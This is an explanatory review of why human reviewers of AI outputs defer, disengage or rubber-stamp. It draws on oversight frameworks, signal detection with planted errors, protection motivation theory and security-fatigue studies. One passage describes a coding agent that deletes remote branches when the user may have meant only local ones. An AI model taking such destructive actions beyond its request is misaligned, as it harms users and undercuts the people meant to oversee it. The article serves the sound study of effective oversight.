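# Self-efficacy in human review of AI outputs: why reviewers defer, disengage or rubber-stamp, and what keeps them checking

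## What reviewers of AI outputs do, and how to tell whether they have given up

In human review of AI output, a person labels, checks, corrects or approves what an AI system produces. Companies use it to prepare training data for later models, hospitals use it on scans and draft notes, and software firms use it to stop coding agents from doing damage. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires effective human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. All of this assumes that the reviewer would notice an error and act on it, which is far from certain. The EU's data protection supervisor warned that simply adding a human to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes and is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful ones (EDPS, 2025).

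Reviewers often face a system that seems more able than they are, and people who doubt that they could find an error have less reason to look for one. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a particular task. It is central to protection motivation theory, according to which people protect against a threat when they judge it serious and likely and believe they can counter it. The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed the theory in 1975 to explain how people respond to frightening health messages, and computer security researchers later adopted it. Few researchers have tested it on people who review AI output as their job, so conclusions about reviewers rely heavily on studies of people who make decisions with AI advice and of computer users who face security threats.

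### Three reviewing jobs

A labeler's work looks like the task that Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, set 2,784 online workers. The worker sees a table of greenhouse gas figures from a company's report. A sentence next to it gives a value, for instance that the company's emissions of a certain type in 2020 were 533 according to the AI, and asks whether this is correct. To answer properly, the worker has to find the right row and the right year, check the unit, and apply some rules about which figures count. Clicking "correct" requires none of that. (The suggestions really came from the researchers, who had written mistakes into some of them.)

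*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a head CT scan as an example of a professional signing off an AI recommendation. An AI tool analyses the scan for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist or emergency doctor reads the images, decides whether the tool is right, and corrects the report if it is wrong. A missed bleed delays treatment, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary procedure.

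The developer's case comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in manual mode asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A developer asked to approve that command would have to notice, in the middle of other work, that it deletes branches on the server, and refuse it.

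In all of these jobs, scrutiny means checking in a way that could reveal an error. A reviewer can look at the screen and click without doing that. The jobs differ considerably in how easily reviewers can find out whether they checked well. The labeler has everything they need on the screen, but the radiologist may find out days later or never, and the developer may find out only after the files are gone.

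### Self-efficacy, confidence and trust

Albert Bandura introduced self-efficacy in work on treating phobias. His *Self-efficacy* (1977) distinguishes two easily confused expectations. An efficacy expectation is the conviction that one can carry out the behavior an outcome requires. An outcome expectancy is the estimate that the behavior will lead to the outcome. For a reviewer, the behavior is finding errors in AI output, and the outcome is less harm. A labeler can be sure of spotting a wrong figure but also sure that nobody will use the correction. Protection motivation theory uses the term "response efficacy" for the belief that a protective action works.

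According to Bandura, efficacy expectations affect whether people attempt a task, how much effort they put in, and how long they persist when it becomes unpleasant. But he added that expectation alone produces nothing if people lack the skill, and that people leave undone many things they could easily do because they have no incentive. A labeler who does not know the accounting rules for emissions will miss a violation, however capable she feels.

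Self-efficacy also varies in magnitude (how difficult a task the person feels able to do), generality and strength. A single question such as "are you good at checking AI?" therefore measures rather little, because the same labeler may feel certain of catching a misread digit but hopeless about catching a misapplied definition.

Confidence is narrower than self-efficacy. It is the felt probability that one particular judgment is correct. Trust concerns the system: how reliable a person thinks it is, and how willing they are to depend on it. *Believing vs. Achieving* (Spitzer and Holstein, 2026) draws roughly these distinctions. Any of the three can change without the others changing. A radiologist may believe that she can generally find the tool's mistakes (self-efficacy), feel only 60% sure about the scan in front of her (confidence), and still be willing to rely on the tool during a night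 shift (trust).

Some experimental evidence supports separating general beliefs from judgments about single cases. Spitzer and Holstein asked 240 people to decide, case by case, whether to predict a person's income bracket themselves or hand the case to an AI. Participants rated their own ability and the AI's before they started, and again for each case. Their general belief about themselves continued to anchor their later judgments. Their view of the AI was less stable, and they rated it higher on specific cases than they had in general. Participants were delegating work rather than reviewing finished output, so the result applies only loosely to reviewers. Still, it suggests that a questionnaire filled in before a shift could miss what a reviewer thinks of the AI when making a decision.

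### Deference, disengagement and rubber-stamping

Suppose the AI gives a company's 2020 emissions as 869, but the table lists 869 under 2019 and 533 under 2020. Three labelers accept the wrong value.

One of them reads the table properly and gets 533, but accepts 869 because she assumes the AI has information she lacks. This is deference, which means adopting the AI's answer over one's own judgment in the belief that the AI is better. Another labeler finds 869 somewhere in the table and moves on without checking the year. This is disengagement, or putting less effort into the review while nominally still doing it. The last labeler clicks "correct" before reading anything, as on the previous forty screens. This is rubber-stamping, or approving as a matter of routine with little or no scrutiny.

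In practice, reviewers move from one of these behaviors to another. Someone who often defers may stop forming their own judgment because it never changes the outcome, and reduced effort can become routine. The distinction still matters because the causes differ. Reviewers defer when they believe the system's judgment is better than theirs, but they can rubber-stamp the output of a system they think is poor.

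Accepting the AI's answer can still be the right decision. In-Mind's popular psychology article *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital tool that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, compared with 80% for doctors. If we also assume that each diagnosis is a yes-or-no matter and that doctor and tool err independently, they will disagree on about 26 of 100 patients, and the tool will be right on about 18 of those. A doctor who overruled the tool at every disagreement would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. Overruling helps only when she has some way of telling that a case is probably one of the eight in which she is right.

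Leaving such cases to the tool is sensible delegation if somebody has measured its accuracy on this kind of patient and nobody mistakes the doctor's signature for an independent check. That mistake is easy to make. As In-Mind points out, patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the approval made it no more accurate. The first condition can also stop being met over time. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) accept that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system works reliably. But they warn that a long run without bad consequences can produce "learned carelessness", a term from earlier research on automation. An observer can't distinguish a doctor who has grown careless from one who delegates on good evidence by their behaviour alone.

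### What effective oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they propose four conditions that an overseer must meet. The first is causal power, which means that intervening makes a real difference. An overseer whose stop button does not work lacks this power. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the system and the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. The third is self-control, the ability to choose an action and follow through, which includes being able to stay attentive. A job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders undermines it. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

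Sterz and colleagues include neither self-efficacy nor competence in their list of conditions, but they treat competence as something that makes the conditions easier to meet. A belief about one's own ability would have to work in the same indirect way. For example, a developer with a working "reject" button and the full command on screen has the power and the information, but he may never read the command if he doubts that he could recognise a dangerous one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies a related idea to job design, linking mastery of the work to epistemic access and suggesting that a motivating, satisfying role makes fitting intentions more likely.

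Gaube and colleagues give more detailed conditions. To monitor a system, people need the relevant cues to be available, and they need to notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention must be feasible without taking too much time or effort. The framework also sets out three increasingly ambitious goals. People may only have to take over when the AI fails, they may have to detect its errors, or they and the AI together may have to do better than either alone, which in the hospital example means beating 90%. Both works are conceptual, and neither tests whether reviewers who meet the conditions catch more errors.

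### Hits, false alarms and the 97% problem

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, to the detection of errors in AI outputs. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. Beck and colleagues classify reviewers' decisions in the same way, but they call accepting a wrong label undercorrection and changing a right one overcorrection.

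The theory assumes that every output leaves the reviewer with some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs make a stronger impression on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a certain level, the response threshold. Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

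d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. A reviewer who cannot tell right from wrong outputs has a d′ of zero, wherever their threshold lies.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and two reviewers each reject 30, one by picking at random and the other by checking the outputs.

| | Rejects at random | Checks |
|---|---|---|
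| Errors caught, of 20 | 0.6 on average | 16 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 980 | 29.4 on average | 14 |
| Hit rate | 3% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 1.4% |
| d′ | 0 | about 3.0 |
| Errors left among approved outputs | 19.4 on average | 4 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Both reviewers approve 970 of 1,000 outputs, but one review is worthless and the other removes four fifths of the errors. A manager who looks only at the approval rate cannot tell them apart. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate for permission prompts, which on its own could come from either kind of reviewer. The approval rate also depends on how good the AI is. If only one output in 1,000 were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

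The reviewer's threshold for rejecting an output also matters. A reviewer with the same d′ of 3.0 who is so reluctant to contradict the AI that she rejects only one correct output in 1,000 would catch nine or ten of the 20 errors. She can tell right outputs from wrong ones as well as her colleague can, but she needs much more evidence before she rejects one. Deference should therefore show up as a higher threshold, whereas disengagement should show up as a lower d′, because a reviewer who looks less carefully gathers less evidence. The two will be harder to tell apart in real cases, since a reviewer who expects to defer may not bother to look.

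Edit counts, like approval counts, don't show whether reviewers are still checking. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers physicians who signed visit notes drafted by AI. In the 960 notes with a usable measure, they changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 143 notes untouched. Some physicians changed about 2% on average and one changed 69%. Those who changed little may have had good drafts or read carelessly, and those who changed a lot may have found many errors or had strong preferences about wording. Counts of discarded drafts are also ambiguous. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians discarded the draft for 42% of 919 messages, but those drafts might not have contained mistakes.

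### What planted errors can show

A planted error is a known mistake inserted among real outputs to see whether the reviewer catches it. An approval rate doesn't show how many errors there were to find, but with planted errors that number is known. Given 20 planted errors, the random reviewer above would most likely catch none or one, and the careful one about 16. Twenty is a small sample (16 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%), but it easily distinguishes these two reviewers. One planted error per person is too few to do this. When Anthropic had a vendor swap one prompt per session for a dangerous command, the test could yield a catch rate for 1,053 testers as a group but very little information about any one of them.

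A test with planted errors also needs some outputs that are known to be right, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Beck and colleagues scored seven tables, four with wrong suggestions and three with right ones. To recognize that one of the right suggestions was correct, workers had to know two different ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% handled that table correctly.

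How often reviewers catch errors depends heavily on the type of error. In the same experiment, workers caught 82% of errors that involved a misspelt or invented value, about 77% of those where the value came from the wrong year or category, and 31% of those where the rules were misapplied. A company that planted only typos would have concluded that its reviewers catch four errors in five. Testers can also plant only mistakes they understand, so the test leaves out any that nobody in the organisation would recognise. The frequency of errors is another concern, because more than half of the scored suggestions in this experiment were wrong, which is very different from one error in fifty.

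It is hard to plant test items with known answers in a task that has no agreed right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 annotators tagged themes in transcripts of community conversations, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions moved the annotators' labels towards the model's. The study also included check questions, based on passages whose labels nearly everyone agrees on. Annotators failed 11.6% of these, and AI help made no significant difference to the failure rate. The checks could confirm that people had understood the basic task, but they did not detect the model's influence on the contestable passages.

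A reviewer who misses a planted error may have deferred to the AI, skimmed, clicked from habit, or never known the rule. One way to find out is to record her own answer before showing her the AI's. If she first answered 533 and then switched to the AI's 869, she deferred. If she answered 869 from the start, the AI did not change her answer. Asking reviewers afterwards is less reliable, since people can feel thorough and still miss defects. Time on screen is also a weak guide. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time spent and accuracy, although slower workers were somewhat more accurate in a regression that grouped people by total time and controlled for other factors. Workers averaged 55 seconds per screen for both correct and incorrect answers.

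## What security research found about self-efficacy and protective behavior

Computer security researchers have studied a problem that resembles the reviewer's for about twenty years. An office worker has to watch for a threat that rarely appears, watching takes time away from her job, and she may suspect that she wouldn't recognise the threat anyway. Protection motivation theory became one of the researchers' main tools for explaining why some people in this position protect themselves and others don't. The researchers built on older work about health, and their evidence comes from computer users.

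### One suspicious email

Suppose an accounts clerk gets an email, apparently from a supplier, asking her to pay future invoices into a new bank account. She can use the button in her email program to report the message as suspicious, or she can change the account number and move on. In *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Systems Security Research*, Haag, Siponen and Liu (2021) describe the steps she would go through to decide, according to Rogers's theory.

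The process starts when an employee gets information about a threat. She may have read a warning from the IT department, seen a colleague get into trouble, or encountered a fraud attempt before, and her personality affects how she interprets it. Unless she feels at least a little concern, she never asks whether she could do anything about the threat.

She then appraises the threat by weighing severity and vulnerability against maladaptive rewards. Severity is how bad it would be if the email were a fraud, and vulnerability is how likely the harm is if she takes no precautions. Maladaptive rewards are what she gains by not protecting the company, such as the few minutes she saves.

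Next she appraises her means of coping. Her response efficacy, the belief that reporting helps, will be low if nobody in IT seems to read the reports. Her self-efficacy depends on whether she thinks she can tell a fake message from a real one and find the report button. The response cost is the time and trouble of reporting, and perhaps an awkward call with a genuine supplier.

Together these produce protection motivation, which researchers usually measure as an intention to act. The clerk may go on to report the email. She may also cope maladaptively, easing her worry without addressing the threat, for instance by telling herself that the bank would stop a fraudulent payment. Either way, the experience affects how she responds next time. If she reports three emails and hears nothing back, she will probably see less point in reporting a fourth.

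A labeler who checks AI-extracted emissions figures could go through the same appraisals:

| Belief | Effect on motivation to check | The labeler's version |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Raises it | A wrong figure would do real damage |
| Vulnerability | Raises it | If I don't check, an error will probably get through |
| Maladaptive reward | Lowers it | I finish sooner if I just click "correct" |
| Response efficacy | Raises it | Somebody will use my correction |
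| Self-efficacy | Raises it | I can find a wrong figure in this table |
| Response cost | Lowers it | Finding the right row takes a minute |

A labeler's mistakes mostly harm other people, and Rogers extended the theory to cover threats to others. Haag and colleagues add that people resort less to denial and other maladaptive coping when someone else is in danger.

The list of beliefs grew over time. Rogers (1975) began with severity, probability and response efficacy, and expected them to multiply. On that rule, a person who thinks a precaution is useless has no motivation to take it, however terrible the threat. Experiments did not support this. As Siponen, Rönkkö and colleagues (2024), in *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Security Behavior Research*, recount, Rogers replaced the rule in 1983. Beliefs now add up within each appraisal:

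threat appraisal = severity + vulnerability − maladaptive rewards

coping appraisal = response efficacy + self-efficacy − response cost

The two appraisals then interact, so the effect of a threat depends on how able to cope a person feels. The change matters for a labeler with high self-efficacy but no response efficacy. She has no reason to check under the old rule, but the new one adds the two beliefs, so her confidence in her ability partly makes up for her belief that checking is useless. That seems hard to believe in her case. Adding may describe typical people well but still fail for someone who sees no value in checking.

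Maddux and Rogers (1983) added self-efficacy to the theory through an experiment, reported in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*. They gave 153 undergraduate smokers made-up educational essays that varied in how they described the likelihood and severity of smoking's health effects, the benefits of quitting, and the reader's ability to control the habit. Students had stronger intentions to follow the advice when the essay described the harm as likely or the remedy as effective. Self-efficacy also raised intentions directly, and its effect depended on two of the other beliefs. Because Maddux and Rogers manipulated self-efficacy instead of just asking about it, their experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than most of the security research that followed. However, it measured what students intended to do, not whether they stopped smoking.

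### Fear, helplessness and fatigue

Some people take a threat seriously and still do nothing about it. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why. Witte wanted to know why fear appeals, messages that try to scare people into following advice, sometimes fail.

Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes how people stop considering a risk message if the threat seems trivial or irrelevant to them. In 1988 US health and environmental authorities urged about 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. Testing was simple and cheap, but most people ignored the advice. They assumed that their own homes had less radon than average and underestimated how serious it was, so feeling able to test made no difference.

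If the threat seems serious, the person weighs it against their efficacy, which in this model combines self-efficacy and response efficacy. They try to control the danger as long as their efficacy outweighs the threat. When the threat starts to outweigh their efficacy, which Witte calls the critical point, they try to control their fear instead. They avoid the subject, play the danger down, or decide that whoever sent the warning is manipulating them.

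If the clerk's efficacy is 5 on some scale, warnings that raise the threat from 2 to 4 make her more careful, but one that raises it to 6 makes her stop reading warnings. With an efficacy of 9 she would have kept becoming more careful, and with an efficacy of 1 she would have given up at the start. These numbers are only illustrative. There is no natural unit for comparing how bad a person thinks a threat is with how able she feels to deal with it, so it is hard to say in advance where a real person's critical point lies.

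This prediction bears more directly than any other in this literature on reviewers who give up. It implies that a doctor who doubts she can find the AI's mistakes will check less if her hospital keeps reminding her that a missed one could kill a patient, while the same reminders will make a more confident colleague check more. Researchers could test this quite easily by varying the warnings and the training and counting how many planted errors each group catches.

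The effect may be uncommon. Pooled experiments on health messages have not identified any circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. Security threats may also be too dull to trigger it. Haag and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study in which security warnings evoked no fear, and a labeler looking at emissions tables probably feels none either. Fear control seems more plausible in a hospital, or for a developer who has already lost files to a bad command.

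People can also give up without being afraid. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier described learned helplessness in the 1960s, after finding that dogs given electric shocks they could not stop later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. The usual explanation is that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. Someone whose reports or corrections repeatedly vanish could learn the same thing. In protection motivation theory, this person has lost response efficacy through experience and may stop acting even if their skills are intact. The theory also includes a related effect, which Haag and colleagues call the boomerang effect, in which a greater threat can make people who cannot carry out the protective behavior feel helpless and push them further towards avoidance or denial. Learned helplessness does not require a growing threat, only a history of failure.

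Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos and colleagues interviewed 40 computer users in early 2011 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They had not planned to ask about weariness, but NIST's *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* (2016) reports that it came up anyway, and that a majority felt overwhelmed by constant alerts and decisions. One person said of security warnings, "I don't pay any attention to those things anymore". According to the researchers, people who face more decisions than they can manage avoid deciding, take the easiest option or act on impulse.

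The interviews show that several of the theory's beliefs can easily weaken at once. Many participants didn't think anyone would want their data (low vulnerability). Some asked how they could protect themselves when large organizations get hacked (low response efficacy). Others thought security was the job of their bank or of someone more experienced. That idea has no obvious place among the six beliefs, but it seems very relevant to a reviewer who assumes another check comes later. As CyberScoop noted, the interviewees did not statistically represent the US population, so the study can't show how common security fatigue is. It also did not measure whether the most tired people behaved least safely.

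These explanations call for different remedies. Someone past Witte's critical point needs to feel more able to cope, and someone who has learned helplessness needs to see that their actions have effects. For fatigue, NIST recommends limiting the number of security decisions people have to make, making the right action simple, and designing for consistency. Training a tired reviewer to feel more capable would not reduce the number of decisions she has to make.

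### What the pooled studies found

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Protection Motivation Theory* (Floyd, Prentice-Dunn and Rogers, 2000) combined 65 studies with about 30,000 participants, covering more than 20 health issues. As expected, higher perceived severity, vulnerability, response efficacy and self-efficacy were associated with stronger intentions to protect oneself and with more protective behavior. So were lower perceived costs of protection and smaller perceived rewards for risky behavior.

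The average effect size was d = 0.52, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If a belief has an effect of this size, and intentions follow bell curves of equal width among people with strong and weak beliefs, the average person with a strong belief has a stronger intention to protect themselves than about 70% of people with a weak one. With groups of equal size, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25, so the belief accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in people's intentions. An effect of this size is worth knowing about when designing a campaign for thousands of people, but it is of little use for predicting what any one of them will do.

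*A Meta-Analysis of Studies on Protection Motivation Theory and Information Security Behaviour* (Sommestad, Karlzén and Hallberg, 2015) combined 28 surveys and was the first security meta-analysis to look closely at the setting. Its results suggest that the theory should fit reviewers a little worse than it fits many other people, though the differences are small. Correlations were on average 0.03 higher when the behavior was voluntary than when it was mandatory, and reviewers usually have to review. Threat appraisal correlated 0.08 more strongly when the threat was to the person than when it was to their employer or someone else, and the harm from poor review usually falls on other people. However, correlations were on average 0.05 higher for specific behaviors than for general ones such as "behaving securely", which should improve the fit for reviewers with specific tasks such as "check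 this figure against this table".

Mou, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *A Test of Protection Motivation Theory in the Information Security Literature*, analysed 92 published studies. Response efficacy and self-efficacy had the largest average effects on security behavior. Severity also predicted intentions, but the evidence for vulnerability was mixed and response cost had no support. The theory again generally worked better in private life than at work. But the link from intention to behavior was strongest in workplaces and where people had to comply with rules, which is more encouraging for applying the theory to reviewers.

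*Examining the Differential Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Information Security Management* (Lowry, Moody and colleagues, 2023) is the largest analysis, covering 383 studies from 341 articles. It first pools the correlations between each pair of beliefs across all the studies that measured both, then fits a whole model to the pooled correlations. This is useful because individual studies usually measure only part of the theory. Efficacy again predicted protection motivation better than threat did. Fear also mattered more than threat, and the results supported Witte's proposal that danger control and fear control are separate processes. Response costs "as currently measured" were ineffective. Maladaptive rewards strongly reduced people's motivation to protect themselves and increased their defensive motivation, the urge to manage the fear.

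*Reliable Behavioural Factors in the Information Security Context* (Mayer, Kunz and Volkamer, 2017) collected path coefficients from individual security studies. A path coefficient is the change in intention, in standard deviations, associated with a rise of one standard deviation in a belief when the other beliefs stay the same. In studies of protection motivation theory, the coefficients ranged from 0.19 to 0.30 for self-efficacy and from 0.06 to 0.31 for response efficacy. These ranges are probably too high because the paper left out results that were not statistically significant.

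Averages also hide disagreement between studies. Newcastle University's review of the theory describes a study of anti-spyware software in which every belief except self-efficacy predicted the intention to adopt it. In a study of backing up data, only self-efficacy and response efficacy had direct effects.

### Why efficacy predicts better than threat

Part of the explanation is that a threat gives people a reason to act, whereas efficacy concerns a particular action. The clerk who worries about fraud could report the email, phone the supplier, ask a colleague or do nothing, and how worried she is doesn't help much in predicting which she will choose. Her beliefs that she can spot a fake and that reporting works relate much more directly to the decision the survey asks about.

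Employees' perceptions of threats at work may also vary too little to predict their behavior. Haag and colleagues report that employees often feel no real concern about threats to their employer's systems. If nearly everyone in an office thinks fraud is bad but not their problem, they will rate its severity similarly, and those ratings can't explain why only some of them report suspicious emails.

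In protection motivation theory, vulnerability means the chance of harm if a person takes no precautions, but people may take their precautions into account when they rate it. A clerk who reports everything suspicious may say she is unlikely to fall for a fraud because she reports everything, while her careless colleague may admit to being at risk. In a survey of the two, feeling vulnerable would appear to make people less careful. This may explain some of the five studies in Haag and colleagues' review in which vulnerability was associated with significantly lower protection motivation.

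The same reasoning casts doubt on some of the evidence for self-efficacy. People who already report suspicious emails have had practice, so they feel able to do it and expect to continue. Their self-efficacy and intention would then be correlated even if neither caused the other. The smoking experiment avoids this problem, but other experiments are less favourable to self-efficacy. In pooled experiments on fear appeals in health, messages influenced behavior more when they included information that the recommended action works, but adding information about people's ability to carry it out made no difference.

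Self-efficacy may still matter despite that result, because a sentence in a leaflet may do little to change it. But the result does suggest that managers should not expect much from telling reviewers they are good at finding errors. Showing reviewers that somebody acts on their corrections might do more.

Reviewing also differs from many of the behaviors in this research. Someone who installs an antivirus program or backs up files knows afterwards that it's done. A labeler who finds nothing wrong in a table may have checked it well or missed the error, and the two feel the same. Her self-efficacy can therefore become much higher or lower than her actual skill without her noticing. The clerk deciding about an email is in a similar position. More generally, Haag and colleagues point out that users often can't tell whether a security precaution made any difference, since a successful attacker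 tries to stay invisible.

### Why the cost of acting seems not to matter

*A Meta-Analytic Structural Equation Modeling Test of Protection Motivation Theory* (Mou, Cohen and Kim, 2017) analyzed 71 security studies and failed to confirm an effect of response cost on intention, as did the two larger analyses that followed. It would still be surprising if cost had no effect, because Floyd and colleagues found that lower costs went with more protection in health, and participants in the NIST interviews complained almost entirely about it.

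Mayer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They found four studies with coefficients between −0.14 and −0.68 and called response cost a reliable factor. But they had excluded non-significant results, which can make a belief look reliable even if it often fails to predict the outcome. Their finding shows that response cost can matter a lot in some studies, but it doesn't contradict the larger analyses, which looked at the average.

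The way these models work offers one explanation for the missing effect. Haag and colleagues count difficulty and complexity among response costs, but a person who finds a task difficult will usually also feel less able to do it. Suppose that self-efficacy correlates 0.40 with the intention to report emails, that cost correlates −0.20 with it, and that cost and self-efficacy correlate −0.50 with each other. (I.e. people who find reporting costly also tend to feel less able to do it.) The path coefficient for cost is then

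(−0.20 − 0.40 × −0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.

Once we know a person's self-efficacy, the trouble of reporting adds nothing to the prediction of their intention to report. Its estimated effect is zero, while self-efficacy keeps its full 0.40. But if that trouble is what makes people feel incapable, a simpler button would still raise both their self-efficacy and their intention.

This overlap shows up when researchers test a new questionnaire, which they do by checking that its answers agree with answers about related concepts but not with answers about different ones. *Self-Efficacy and Security Behavior* (Borgert, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed how security researchers had done this for self-efficacy. Researchers treated response cost as a related concept in 16 models and as a different one in another 16, so they evidently do not agree on whether it should be related to self-efficacy.

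Cost also overlaps with maladaptive rewards. Mayer and colleagues give the time it takes to enter a password as an example of a cost, and the time saved by bypassing a security procedure as an example of a reward. The minutes the clerk would spend on reporting are the same minutes she saves by not reporting, so a study can record them as either. This may partly explain why Lowry and colleagues found a strong effect for rewards and none for costs, and their analysis does not show that a reviewer's time is unimportant.

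Most surveys also measure intentions, and intending to act is easier than acting. A clerk filling in a questionnaire on a quiet afternoon can sincerely say that she would report a suspicious email, but reporting one is harder when she has forty invoices to process before lunch.

### How far to trust the surveys

Haag and colleagues reviewed 67 papers from 2005 to 2017 that applied the theory to security. Of these, 76.1% tested their model with a survey at a single point in time, 10.4% used laboratory experiments and 3.0% used field experiments. A one-off survey can show that people who feel able to protect themselves also intend to do so, but not whether raising their self-efficacy would change their behavior, which is what an employer would want to know. Trials of phishing training come closer to showing this because they record what people do with a fake email.

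Coverage of the theory was also uneven. Self-efficacy appeared in 91.0% of the papers and response cost in 53.7%. Fewer than one in ten covered the rewards of not protecting oneself, and only 6.0% covered maladaptive coping. The lack of research on maladaptive coping is the most serious gap for the study of reviewers who give up, because security researchers have a lot of data on why people intend to be careful but very little on what people do when they aren't.

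Studies of security self-efficacy are hard to combine because they measure it in different ways. Borgert and colleagues found 174 studies, with 55,758 participants and 173 different measures. Only five measures appeared more than once, and no study reported whether people gave similar answers when asked again later. If some questionnaires cover a specific activity, as Bandura advised, and others cover general comfort with computers, a meta-analysis will average answers to different questions. The average may still be informative, but a company can't use it to choose a questionnaire for its reviewers.

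Security researchers also disagree about how to use the theory. In an influential 2015 paper, Boss, Galletta and colleagues argued that studies should test the whole model, use fear appeals, measure fear, and record behavior as well as intentions. Siponen and colleagues reject these as general requirements. They show that Rogers often tested only parts of his theory, and they argue that he did not give fear the role Boss and colleagues assign to it. They also object to preferring whichever model explains the most variation. Adding age to a drug trial, for example, would help predict who dies but wouldn't necessarily reveal anything about the drug.

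Siponen and colleagues criticize a set of rules for using the theory, so their paper is not evidence that the theory is wrong. One part of the dispute is whether studies should measure fear. Lowry and Moody, who helped write the 2015 paper, later found with colleagues that fear is central, which supports measuring it. Their analysis came out before the critique, so it isn't a reply to it. The finding also depends on whether the original studies really measured fear. Haag and colleagues doubt this, because the 2015 paper used statements such as "My computer might become unusable due to malware", which sounds more like a judgment of vulnerability.

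For reviewers, Boss and colleagues have the stronger case on recording behavior. Studying intentions can be useful when people mostly do what they intend, but a reviewer can fully intend to check every output and still stop noticing errors after an hour. A questionnaire about intentions would not detect that. Haag and colleagues describe a similar gap in a security experiment, where people's answers about risk poorly predicted whether they would disregard security warnings until the researchers had shown them a simulated hacker attack.

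Behavior also needs careful interpretation. In another study that Haag and colleagues discuss, researchers warned 1,800 students about a fictional threat and urged them to install a protective program that couldn't detect anything. Of the students, 1,402 did not respond, and the researchers never found out why. These students may have been indifferent, tired or unsure how to install the program. Some may have noticed that an unexpected message telling them to install unknown software looked like an attack, in which case ignoring it was the protective behavior.

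## How doubt about one's own ability leads to deference

University students who use AI for coursework have a choice much like the accounts clerk's. They can check what the AI wrote, which takes time, or hand it in unchecked. Du (2026) used protection motivation theory to study this choice in *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention*. Du surveyed 432 students through a Chinese online platform, all of whom had used AI-generated content for learning. They rated 24 statements from 1 to 5, covering the theory's six beliefs, their motivation to protect themselves, and their intention to verify AI content before using it.

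The table below gives a shortened statement for each belief and the path coefficient for its link to protection motivation. The last column describes what differs for someone who reviews AI output as a job.

| Belief | Statement students rated | Link to motivation | For a paid reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Inaccurate AI content may harm my learning | 0.19 | The harm mostly reaches other people |
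| Vulnerability | I may trust wrong content by mistake | 0.17 | Depends on how often the AI errs and who checks next |
| Maladaptive reward | Not checking saves me time | −0.21 | Also earns more if the job pays per item |
| Response efficacy | Checking helps me find wrong information | 0.24 | Somebody also has to act on the correction |
| Self-efficacy | I am able to judge whether AI content is reliable | 0.22 | The AI may still seem the better judge |
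| Response cost | Checking takes too much time | −0.18 | The employer decides how much time there is |

All six beliefs had effects in the direction the theory predicts. Motivation in turn predicted the intention to verify, with a coefficient of 0.52. Multiplying 0.22 by 0.52 gives the effect of self-efficacy on intention in this model, about 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.18). This effect is small. If one student's self-efficacy is a standard deviation higher than another's and their other beliefs are the same, we should expect her intention to verify to be about a tenth of a point higher on the five-point scale.

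The model may underestimate the effect of self-efficacy on intention, because it lets self-efficacy act only through motivation. Self-efficacy correlated 0.50 with motivation, and the coefficient from motivation to intention was 0.52, so this route can explain a correlation of about 0.52 × 0.50 = 0.26 between self-efficacy and intention. The actual correlation was 0.43. Perhaps feeling able to check makes students plan to check without making them more motivated to protect themselves, or perhaps students who rate themselves favorably on one question tend to do so on others. The 0.52 also needs some caution, because "it is necessary to take action" against inaccurate AI content and "I intend to verify" it mean nearly the same thing.

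Du also found three combinations of beliefs that went with a strong intention to verify. Response efficacy, the belief that checking works, was part of all three. Self-efficacy was central to one, minor in another, and made no difference in the third, where students also saw little to gain from skipping checks. Some students apparently intend to check AI content without feeling especially good at it.

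### What people who use AI at work report

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI risks and resilience*, also based their survey of 789 generative AI users on protection motivation theory. People who saw a greater risk of hallucinations (false statements that an AI presents as fact) had more negative attitudes to AI and did more to verify its information. This supports the part of the theory about threats but doesn't show whether people who doubt their own ability check less.

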